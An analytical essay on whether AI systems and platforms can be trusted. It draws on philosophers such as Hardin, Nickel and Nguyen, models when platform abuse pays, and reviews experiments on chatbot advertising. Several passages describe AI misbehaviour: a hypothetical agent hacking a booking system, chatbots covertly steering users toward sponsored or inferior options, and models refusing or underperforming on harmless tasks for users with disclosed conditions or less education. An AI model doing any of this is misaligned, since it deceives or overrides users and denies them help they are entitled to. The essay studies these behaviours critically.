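One can resist the argument by denying that trust requires a special motive. *Being Pragmatic about Trust* (Nickel 2017) develops Hardin's suggestion that a good account of trust should help explain how people come to cooperate and build institutions. In Nickel's version of the trust game, Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80. She expects him to return some of it because she believes he sees her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would say she doesn't trust him. But if her gamble pays off, the two may begin to cooperate regularly, just as they might if she had believed in his goodwill.

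Nickel's main example is the French explorer La Salle's arrival by canoe at a settlement of the Illinois people. Both sides had weapons ready. Each then held out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signalled peace, and soon the Illinois were feeding the visitors by hand. Suppose trust requires a belief in the other side's goodwill or integrity. Then either the two sides didn't trust each other, so trust can't explain how they began to cooperate, or each believed in the other's goodwill, which is implausible and would have been irrational on so little evidence.

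Nickel says that this argument is not conclusive, and he is writing about people. It might be extended to machines, since reliance on machines also shapes institutions, as when a series of faulty monitors leads to a safety standard. But an account that counts all such reliance as trust no longer distinguishes trust from reliance.

Treating trust as simply reliance may also fail Hardin's test, which is that the concept of trust should help explain things. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* accepts the test and concludes that trust can't simply be reliance, because the things people rely on have too little in common. For example, a river that floods and a friend who breaks a promise both upset somebody's plans, but preventing a repetition might mean building an embankment in the first case and requires talking to the friend in the second.

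Nickel doesn't treat all reliance as trust. On one account that he thinks passes the test well, the truster expects the trustee to become more reliable on learning that someone is relying on them. The trustee may respond out of fear for their reputation or for some cunning reason. Nickel contrasts this with confidence, which rests on solid information about how someone or something will behave, and which people can have in institutions and physical objects. Nissenbaum uses the word in a similar way. The parents have confidence in an ordinary monitor in this sense, because it works no better when they are depending on it. Relaxing the requirement about motives therefore isn't enough to let them trust the monitor.

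Everyday language doesn't settle the matter either. Nickel points out that "reliability" and "trustworthiness" can both be translated into Dutch as *betrouwbaarheid*, so the sharp distinction English speakers draw may not be universal. But *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that people's talk of trusting bridges and cars doesn't prove that these are proper objects of trust.

### Trust as not asking

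The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that people do trust objects, although in a different way from how they trust each other. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he says that trusting something to do a job means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. The truster is disposed to accept that the thing will work and to brush aside doubts about whether to accept it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both dispositions.

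Rock climbers show how trust differs from reliance. A beginner halfway up a wall relies completely on the rope and may know that modern ropes hardly ever break, but still can't stop thinking about the rope. One training method is to have beginners jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. Experienced climbers rely on the rope no more than beginners do, but they have stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb.

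Nguyen's best evidence concerns people. After another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions. But he no longer trusted them, because he couldn't stop worrying about what they might do. If that description is right, at least some trust isn't a belief about anyone's motives.

The account also allows for a neutral attitude between trust and distrust. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy ground and has no settled attitude towards the average hiking path, which he will start to examine if it gets bumpy.

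Nguyen's account of trust fits platforms well. He says that when he trusts Google, he lets the order of its search results direct his attention almost as if it were part of his own thinking. The naive user in Cen and colleagues' model clicks in much the same way, while the strategic user is wary of each click. A κ-trustworthy platform is one on which users lose nothing by clicking without questioning the platform.

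The drawback of this account is that it describes the truster's state of mind and implies very little about the trustee. A viewer who lets one video play after another trusts the recommender in this sense, whether it serves or exploits her. Baier described trust as a vulnerability that the truster accepts, but this viewer may never have noticed that she is vulnerable.

Nguyen offers this kind of trust as an addition to trust in agents, and he doesn't claim that objects can be guilty of anything. He can therefore agree with Ryan that a machine owes its users nothing. Ryan would still object to calling this trust. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as something like another person, and Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced because it deceives people about what AI can do. That objection is much less convincing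 when a climber trusts a rope and knows exactly what it is.

### Doing what it is for

Engineers often call systems "trustworthy" if they simply do their job. The 1999 report *Trust in Cyberspace*, from the US Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, applied the word to systems that perform as expected in correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability. This usage partly resembles a philosophical theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to J. Adam Carter, who compares trusting to shooting an arrow. Trust succeeds if the trustee takes care of the task as entrusted, just as a shot succeeds if it hits the target.

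If trustworthiness only requires good performance, a monitor that always phones when the child cries is trustworthy, and nobody has to consider whether it has motives. Engineers can also test for performance, which they can't do for goodwill. But this definition doesn't distinguish a trustworthy neighbour from Kant, whose walks were regular enough for people to tell the time by them.

It also leaves open whose expectations count. A recommender designed to maximise viewing time is working as intended when it keeps someone up until three in the morning. The company that built it may find it entirely trustworthy, while the viewer has good reason not to. Cen and colleagues' definition is of this kind, since it is based on a platform's results, but it avoids the problem by measuring those results in terms of the user's payoff.

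### Trusting the makers through the machine

Perhaps people can trust the monitor's manufacturer, if not the monitor itself. Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) wrote in *Trust Online* that "people trust people, not technology." They argued that trust exists between those who can feel and offer goodwill, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal. These capacities require consciousness and agency, which no technology had at the time.

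One of their examples shows how natural this position is. Customers who read Amazon's book recommendations assumed that the company's staff had chosen the books, until it emerged that publishers had sometimes paid to have theirs included. The website had worked as its designers intended, so customers could complain that the company had misled them but not that the website was faulty.

Friedman and colleagues also argue that people who treat a technical fault as a breach of trust, such as a server crash that loses their files, waste effort looking for bad intentions when they could be working on repairs. They also respond to the suggestion that a system as complex as the Internet creates an "atmosphere" of trust and so takes part in it. They answer that people use their surroundings as evidence about one another, so a dark street may make someone wary of a stranger, not of the street itself.

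Ryan says much the same about eBay. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that people can trust a whole network of human and artificial agents, with eBay's auctions as an example. Ryan answers that the parts can be separated, because users rely on the algorithms that suggest related products and trust the company and its staff to act against fraud.

The view that trust in an artefact is really trust in its designers is harder to apply when the designers don't know what their product will do. A programmer who writes a rule for choosing books can say what the rule is. The developers of a trained model choose its data and objective, but they cannot fully predict the behaviour that training produces. Nguyen makes this objection, arguing that many of the artefacts people trust are now beyond their creators' ability to understand or control.

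Friedman and colleagues accept that trust in makers has limits. If an office block collapses in an earthquake far stronger than building standards allow for, the engineers have not betrayed anyone, because they could not have prevented it. If the same reasoning applied to trained models, developers could escape blame for almost anything surprising that a model did by saying they could not have prevented it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over machines that learn to be fairly held responsible for what those machines do.

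Ryan disagrees. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying that the car was autonomous. A good reason to agree is that the manufacturer chose to sell a car whose behaviour it could not fully predict, whereas the engineers did not choose to have an earthquake.

Customers can't necessarily trust a company to do everything it is responsible for. Parents who hire through a babysitting agency know that it can't control what the sitter does on the job, but they trust it to check references, act on complaints and drop anyone careless. Users can similarly trust the developer of a trained model to test it before release, monitor its behavior and withdraw it if necessary, but they can hardly trust the developer to choose a good video for them, since nobody at the company makes that choice.

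Trust in the makers therefore doesn't fully account for trust in the product. In Nguyen's example, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope gets little help from knowing that the manufacturer meant well, because the climber needs to know what has happened to the rope since it was made. Similarly, the behavior of a feed that has learned from one person's clicks for three years depends partly on those clicks.

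Ryan also argues that calling AI trustworthy would give machines a status they don't deserve and help companies escape responsibility. These are reasons to be careful with the word, but they don't show that trust in a machine is impossible. A customer can blame both a careless shop assistant and the shop. Similarly, if it ever made sense to hold a machine to account, people could still hold its makers responsible.

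### Agents with goals

Another reply to the original argument is that some machines are agents. *Data over dialogue* discusses a version of this reply by Georg Starke and co-authors, who write about medical AI. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a key once used in Berlin apartment houses. The key made tenants lock up, because they could take it out only after locking the door from the other side. They argue that a medical system likewise has intentions insofar as it plays an active part in what doctors and patients do. *Data over dialogue* rejects this as a basis for trust, because if influencing people were enough for having intentions, speed bumps would have them too.

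The AI agents of 2026 are a more serious challenge than the key. They carry out tasks over many steps and choose each step themselves. Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, systems designed for specific or limited tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative. An agent that can both plan a journey and repair a spreadsheet is not narrow in his sense. Its responses are also not "pre-defined and programmed", as he says AI's imitations of emotion are, because developers train such systems instead of writing out their replies.

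*From Trust to Trustworthiness* was written about people, but it suggests a way to test these agents. People count on someone when they plan around an expectation that will leave them worse off if it proves false. They can also count on a river to stay within its banks, but the river can't anticipate what they will do. A dog can, and adjusts its behaviour to theirs. Human beings can also recognise that someone's plans depend on them and treat this as a reason to act. On this account, a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on them.

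Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent that she must be in Leeds by noon for her sister's wedding. The agent rejects the cheapest route because it has a four-minute connection, and explains that if she missed the connection she would miss the wedding. Unlike a printed timetable, the agent took account of what she stood to lose, so in its behaviour, at least, it responded to her dependence. On Nickel's broad version of responsiveness, which requires little in the way of motives, the agent is more responsive than the baby monitor.

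Critics can reply that the agent used her dependence as information without treating it as a reason, but it is unclear what more treating it as a reason would involve. If the agent would have to feel something, the dispute is again about consciousness. If it would have to respond to her dependence in a wide range of cases, including ones where doing so means giving something up or nobody is checking, the question is partly empirical.

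Developers can make consideration for users one of the aims of training. Nobody thinks less of a sitter's consideration for children because her parents taught it to her, so training alone is a weak reason to call an agent's consideration unreal. A better objection is that training may produce something other than what the developers wanted. Suppose the traveller's train is full, and the agent breaks into the rail company's booking system to get her a seat. Its developers would call this misaligned, meaning contrary to what they intended.

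Such conduct would make it harder to say that an agent has no goals except its makers', but it would also be poor evidence of goodwill. The agent would have pursued the seat persistently while ignoring the passenger it displaced and the trouble the traveller might face at the station. A system can have goals, in the sense that it keeps finding ways to bring something about, without caring about the person who asked for it.

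Hardin's theory requires the trustee to value the relationship, though not to care about the other person. A machine can have goals without valuing a relationship. A chess program pursues checkmate whether or not its opponent will ever play again, and an agent whose goal is to book a seat has finished once the seat is booked. To meet Hardin's condition, the agent would have to count it as a loss if the traveller booked her next journey with a rival, and treat her well for that reason. An agent can plan skilfully and persist in its task without doing this.

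A developer could try to supply the missing motive by rewarding the agent whenever users return. Such an agent would come closer to Hardin's description, but an existing objection to his theory would also apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another sexist employer, who treats women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They don't know this, so he can ignore their interest in not being objectified and still keep them. An agent trained to bring users back would likewise have a reason to look after the interests they would notice it neglecting, but no such reason to look after the others.

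Hawley's account gives a different result, because an agent can at least say the words that normally create a commitment. Suppose it tells the traveller that it will check for delays at six, and she plans her morning around that. If the company takes responsibility for what its agent tells customers, as a shop does for what its assistants say, then the company has made her a commitment that she can trust it to keep. If the company disclaims what the agent says, it is hard to see who has committed to anything.

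Hardin's account also points to the company. If anyone in this arrangement has an interest in keeping the traveller as a customer, it is the company, because it loses her money when she cancels her subscription, whatever the agent has learned to want.

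## Whether a platform's need for users protects any one user

A company that loses money whenever a customer cancels has a reason to treat its customers well, and on Hardin's account such a reason can make it trustworthy. But when a platform with millions of users abuses their trust, it loses only those who notice and leave, whereas the shopkeeper who cheated his supplier lost every future delivery.

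Suppose each user is worth $100 to a platform over the time they are likely to stay. The platform could earn another $6 per user by secretly letting advertisers pay for places among its recommendations. If 5% of users leave because of this, the platform loses an average of $5 per user and gains $6, so it profits from the abuse. If 10% leave, it loses $10 per user for the same $6 gain, so the abuse leaves it worse off.

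### How many users have to leave

Let g be what the platform gains per user from an abuse, V what a user's continued custom is worth to it, and s the share of users who leave because of the abuse. If the platform collects the gain before anyone goes, the abuse pays when

g > sV, which is the same as s < g/V.

In the example, g/V is 6/100, so the company gains overall if fewer than 6% of its users leave. If 5% of a million users leave, it loses 50,000 users worth 5 million in total and takes in 6 million.

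The same sum applies to a man who has a 5% chance of getting caught if he betrays a friend. If the betrayal is worth 6 to him and the friendship 100, he also gains on average. But he has to guess the odds, and he may lose the whole friendship. A large platform can try the change on 1% of its users, count how many leave, and drop the change if too many do.

Having many users also weakens each one's position. Among a million users, one who would certainly leave adds only a millionth to s, so their protection depends mostly on how everyone else would react. Careful users therefore protect careless ones, as long as the platform treats them all alike. Neither effect appears in the game that Cen and colleagues analyse, because it has only one user.

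People leave because of an abuse only if they notice it and decide that leaving is worth the trouble. If d is the share who notice and ℓ is the share of those who then leave, then s = dℓ and the abuse is profitable when g > dℓV. In the example, more than 12% of people have to notice before the company loses by its abuse if half of those who notice leave, and more than 24% if only a quarter leave.

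Their decision depends on the alternatives. Say a user gets 50 from the platform, would get 40 from its best rival, and would lose 15 by moving, because their contacts and history are on the old one. Moving would leave them with 25, so the platform can take away up to half of what they get, in full view, without losing them. In general, a user who notices will leave only if

a > (u − r) + k,

where a is what the abuse costs the user, u is what they got from the platform before, r is what the best alternative offers and k is the cost of moving. A rival that offered 48 would cut the platform's margin from 25 to 17. A law that let people take their data with them might cut it further by lowering k.

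Competition does not deter an abuse that nobody notices, and it can make abuse more tempting. Rivals usually force a company to accept less profit per user, which lowers V. If competition raised ℓ, the share of noticers who leave, from a quarter to a half but cut V from 100 to 40, the company's expected loss from each noticer, ℓV, would fall from 25 to 20.

Reputation can protect users even when few of them notice an abuse. A buyer cheated by a seller on a marketplace such as eBay can leave a bad rating, which later buyers may see before they pay. If each person who leaves takes w others along, the platform's or seller's loss rises from dℓV to dℓ(1 + w)V. With w at 3, the company in the example would lose more than it gained from its abuse once 1.5% of users left on their own.

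Ratings work best where customers can compare experiences, as when several buyers have the same complaint that their parcels never arrived. People who ask a chatbot for advice probably ask different questions in private, so they cannot easily tell from someone else's answer whether their own was biased.

### Why people stay

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on an argument TikTok and Instagram might make, that people keep returning because the platforms treat them well. For these two platforms, it also casts doubt on a similar approach economists often use, which measures what a product is worth to people by how much they would want in return for giving it up.

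More than 1,000 American college students took part. Users of each platform named the payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they knew the researchers would pick an amount at random and offer it only if their answers implied they would accept it. The researchers then asked how the payment would change if they were also asking other students to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together.

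| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would *pay* for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap: people feel they have to use something because others do, though they would rather it did not exist. When the researchers asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. This was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. A general dislike of technology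 doesn't seem to explain the result, since only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps.

It is less clear how many users are trapped. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% in the table. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure than the table does, 57%. The mass deactivation was also only a possibility. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the experiment's fuller write-up, says it would go ahead at a university only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Students may also worry more than older people about what their friends are doing without them.

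Even so, the experiment shows how a platform can need its users without having to serve them well. A student who quits Instagram on her own becomes the only person she knows without it, and this alternative gets worse as more of her classmates join. In the terms used above, r is low, so the platform can take a lot from her before she leaves.

A company can also keep its customers by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that iPhones use for texts exchanged with other kinds of phone. The colour doesn't improve the iPhone, but it may make teenagers embarrassed not to own one. A babysitter who wants the parents to call again has no comparable way to make things unpleasant for families who don't hire her.

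Instagram's owner wants these students to come back. On Hardin's account, this gives the company a reason to look after their interests only to the extent that they would otherwise leave. People who can leave together seem to be in a stronger position, since users in the second row of the table wanted $16 less to give up TikTok, and $10 less to give up Instagram, when others might leave too.

### Who notices when a chatbot is selling

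A chatbot can work advertisements into its advice instead of putting them in a separate box, as a search engine can. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people can detect this. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and the groups of participants differed in how the system promoted these books.

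Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
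| Chatbot displayed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people without warning them, 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 14.6% did. Most of those who noticed could name a promoted book, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious. Labels helped people recognise the promotion. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels, but the drop was not statistically significant.

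People may be more likely to notice advertising when they haven't asked for a product. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants saw a chatbot recommend particular Amazon products for better sleep, and they overwhelmingly recognised this as manipulative advertising. A shopper who asks for a book expects the chatbot to recommend one, so a recommendation arouses no suspicion. A general decline in quality would not reveal the advertising either. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to include advertisements lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

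Hiding an abuse can also make it less profitable. Compared with search, ordinary persuasion raised sponsored choices by 38.8 percentage points and hidden persuasion by only 18.3. Secrecy weakened persuasion far more in a political field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

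This experiment tells us more about g than about d, because it measured how well the hidden arguments worked rather than how many people spotted them. The results are reassuring about attempts to change people's politics in passing, but less so about shopping, where the customer raises the subject and the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, then told them about the sponsorship and offered the swap again. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, so only around one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

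If one in seven of the 22.3% who noticed ordinary persuasion left a platform, it would lose about 3.2% of its users. The company in the example would then gain 6 per user and lose 3.2, leaving it 2.8 better off. Hidden persuasion sells less, so it would earn the company about 2.8 per user and cost it 2.1, leaving it only 0.7 better off. On these figures, the company would abuse its users' trust and make little effort to hide it.

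Giving up a book differs from leaving a platform, and the steering did these readers little harm. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were probably about as good as the others. People might react more strongly to advice that cost them money or made them unhappy.

Users would still have to notice that they had been badly advised. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants consulted an AI adviser about financial decisions, such as which weight-loss medication to buy, or emotional ones, such as what to do after a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, which after a fight might be blaming oneself or avoiding the friend. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options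 by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser in the financial cases and 87.2% in the emotional ones.

### What advertisers want

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to logged-in American adults on its Free and Go tiers (PPC Land, *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks*). *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that by September ads appeared in nearly half of American desktop users' conversations about video games. In October the company had 100,000 advertisers, up from 60,000 two weeks earlier (MediaPost, *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days*, 2026).

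OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also lets people on the free tier turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages. The promise could be expensive to keep, because an advertiser would presumably pay much more for an answer that favored its product than for a space beside an impartial one. In the e-book experiment, showing sponsored books first made little difference, but letting the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them.

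Advertisers may have reason to ask for more than they are getting. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT advertisement is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same rate of return as on Google. One known account paid $1.72 per click, though a single account is weak evidence about prices in general. If most advertisers are overpaying, OpenAI will eventually have to charge less or make the advertisements work better, and biasing answers would be one way to make them work better. This does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

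A platform that sells advertising deals repeatedly with both advertisers and users, and it wants to keep both. Advertisers are better at protecting themselves. A shop that advertises can count its sales, compare ChatGPT with Google and move its budget next month, so both d and ℓ are high. A user who buys a mediocre tent on a chatbot's advice may never learn that a better one was available at the same price. If the platform has to disappoint either the advertiser or the user, repeated dealings give it more reason to disappoint the user.

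Advertisers need users to stay on the platform. But an individual advertiser wants to make a sale this week, and the platform and other advertisers would bear most of the harm if users lost trust.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its test of advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them. One would expect these results whether the advertisements did no harm or did harm that nobody noticed. The figures measure users' trust, which can stay high while a platform becomes less trustworthy. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check whether someone has adjusted a model's answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training.

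The lack of protest is a little surprising. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% considered advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% considered them acceptable. Perhaps people tolerate more than they tell researchers they will. Or perhaps they were worried about hidden advertisements, which several respondents mentioned, and mind visible ones less.

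Outsiders can notice some problems on users' behalf. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions nudged them towards it. The new study looked for ways ordinary users could counter this. Its most effective short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

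This trick helps people who suspect that they need it, but everyone else gets the expensive flight unless publicity about such tests persuades the company to stop. If users do better by wording their questions defensively, the platform isn't κ-trustworthy for them.

### Character.AI's last round

So far V has been large because the platform expected to stay in business. Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Many had talked to the same characters for weeks or months, and the company had stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

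The company proposed to auction its users' chats along with the rest of its business. A coalition of state attorneys general had filed the court notice two days after the bankruptcy, reserving their right to object to a sale, and in November they objected. Giella counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among them in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The attorneys general said Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The only publicly named bidder was formed a day before the company selected it.

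In 2025 Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, calling this the right thing to do. The proposed sale, with the auction due on 1 December, still included minors' stored chats. Giella reports that Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" and urged the court to change the auction's terms.

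When a company is selling its business, V is close to zero, so almost any gain from breaking users' trust is worth taking. Hardin worried about this endgame, but chatbot users are more exposed to it than the supplier was. Once she expected the shopkeeper to cheat, she could stop delivering and risk no more stock. Someone who has confided in a character for a year can stop writing, but the company still has what they wrote, and it has more to sell the longer they trusted it.

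A buyer that keeps such a service running can keep earning money from its users, which gives it some reason to treat them well, though perhaps not a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer paid $40 million for a service with 20 million monthly users, or $2 per user. If it expected to earn about $2 from each user, an abuse that earned 12 cents per user would be profitable as long as fewer than 6% of them left. A buyer might hope to earn much more than it paid, in which case fewer departures would make the abuse unprofitable.

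Transferring the chats isn't necessarily a betrayal, since someone who has spent months building a story with a character might be upset if a new owner kept the character but lost the story. It would be different if the buyer wanted the archive for some other purpose. A promise never to sell data gives users little reason to expect either kind of transfer.

The users' ability to leave gave them little protection here. The protection they did have came from officials who could object in court. Hardin would call this relying on the law rather than trusting the company.

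### Duties of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that the law impose duties of loyalty on platforms, much as it does on doctors and lawyers. Patients tell a doctor things that could be used against them, and they usually can't judge her advice. They could find another doctor if she misused what they told her, but the law doesn't rely on that alone to protect them.

A legal duty adds a term to the leaving condition. If e is the chance that the authorities catch an abuse and F is the penalty per user, the abuse now pays only when

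g > sV + eF.

In the example, suppose that 3% of users would leave. The company would lose 3 per user and gain 6, so an expected penalty above 3 per user would deter it. If the authorities caught one such abuse in ten, F would have to exceed 30 per user.

The main attraction of a duty is that e need not depend on whether users notice. An inspector could read the instructions a company gives its chatbot, and would detect an order to promote certain books far more reliably than the readers in the experiment did. But inspectors would need the power to look, because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A duty could also survive the last round if it bound whoever bought the data.

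Lina Khan and David Pozen object that duties of loyalty conflict with the platforms' business model. A doctor earns her fee by treating the patient, and her serious conflicts of interest mostly come from side arrangements, as when a drug company offers her a holiday. A platform funded by advertising earns its money by holding people's attention and selling access to it. A strict duty of loyalty might therefore forbid its main business, while a duty weak enough to permit that business might not achieve much. The weak duty could even do harm if it let a company advertise itself as legally loyal to its users, since people would then trust it more even though it was no more trustworthy.

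One reply is that the conflict is the reason for having the duty. Nobody would need a law against disloyalty if disloyalty weren't profitable, and companies have to obey the law even when breaking it would make their shareholders richer. The duty can also be specific. A law could allow advertisements beside a chatbot's answers but forbid payments from influencing the answers themselves. OpenAI says it already follows this rule, so such a law would only prevent it from changing its policy. The law would also go further than requiring labels, which did little to stop the chatbot in the e-book experiment from persuading people.

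This reply works well for a chatbot whose advertisements are separate from its advice. It works less well for a video feed, where the company can be disloyal without taking a bribe, by choosing whatever keeps people watching. Sometimes that is also what they want to watch. A court would have to decide how much of a viewer's time a loyal platform may take up, and Khan and Pozen's objection is hardest to answer on that question.

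Even a strict duty of loyalty would not help the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment. A platform could be loyal to each user and still make them worse off than if it had never existed, because each uses it partly to avoid missing what the others are doing. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore favour restricting the design features that make people afraid of being left out. Such rules would also help students who have never opened an account. These students were willing to pay even more than the users to have the platforms switched off.

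## Whether trustworthiness depends on which user and which system are involved

A legal duty of loyalty would require a platform to be loyal to all its users, but people are usually trustworthy toward some people and not others. In Hardin's example, a sitter can be trustworthy for a family she wants to keep working for but not for another family. Someone who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy therefore still has to find out whether it is trustworthy for people like them and whether the chatbot they open next month will be the same system.

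### Trustworthy to whom?

*Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2021) discusses national identification systems, which people use to prove who they are to governments and businesses. According to most theories, trustworthiness is relative to a truster and a task. For instance, a military drone that protects one army is hardly trustworthy to the opposing army. Since any population contains people whose interests conflict, it is hard to see, on this view, how one identification system could be trustworthy to all of them.

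Smart and colleagues argue that a system can be trustworthy in an absolute sense, meaning trustworthy to everyone. They begin with a woman who keeps her promises to her friends. She isn't a promise-breaker just because she has made no promises to strangers. Likewise, if Bill is about to count on Jane for something she won't do, she can tell him so, and she then betrays no trust by not doing it. On this account, being trustworthy means preventing mistaken expectations in the people who rely on you, either by doing what they expect or by warning them that you won't. A system that gives everyone's mistaken expectations equal weight is trustworthy in the absolute sense. Even the drone could be, as long as it never led the enemy to count on it.

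This works well for Jane because Bill can ask somebody else, but it works less well for a system that people have to use. If a fingerprint reader fails for one manual worker in ten and the government says so openly, the workers have accurate expectations, but some still can't collect their pensions.

Smart and colleagues also want such systems to have public commitments, for instance on privacy, that constrain what they do. A commitment to serve manual workers would help them more than honesty about the fingerprint reader. But the account doesn't require that commitment, and a system openly committed to serving only the rich could do so without breaking a commitment to anyone. Whether a public system *should* merit everyone's trust depends partly on what it owes people, which accurate expectations don't settle.

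Commitments can also conflict. A system that must obey every official can't keep a promise to protect citizens' data from officials. Similarly, a chatbot that took orders from advertisers couldn't keep a promise to protect its users from them.

The account at least gives chatbots a usable minimum standard, which is to serve their users equally well or warn the ones they will serve worse.

### What chatbots do with information about the user

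Some AI agents do worse at harmless tasks when given a little information about the user. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave several models 176 multi-step tasks from a safety benchmark, in harmful and harmless versions. The request came alone, after a short bio of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels, or after the same bio with the sentence "I have a mental health condition" added. Another model scored how fully the agent had completed each task. The table gives average scores on the harmless versions.

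| Model | No bio | Ordinary bio | Bio with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Not every model reacted this way. GPT-5 mini, for example, stayed near 75% throughout. Models also tended to refuse more harmless tasks when given the added information, which probably explains some of the lost points.

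More than half of each model's drop in the table came from the ordinary bio. The table is therefore weak evidence of stigma, since details like a taste for films can't carry much of it. Perhaps the models took irrelevant personal details as a sign that the request was odd, especially since these tasks were harmless counterparts of malicious ones. Yildirim describes the effects of the disclosure itself as modest and not always statistically reliable.

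An older experiment, reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found cruder differences. The researchers put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, with short bios that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. Claude refused to answer less-educated users with non-native English almost 11% of the time, against 3.61% when the question came without a bio. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the bios were caricatures, and developers have since replaced all three models.

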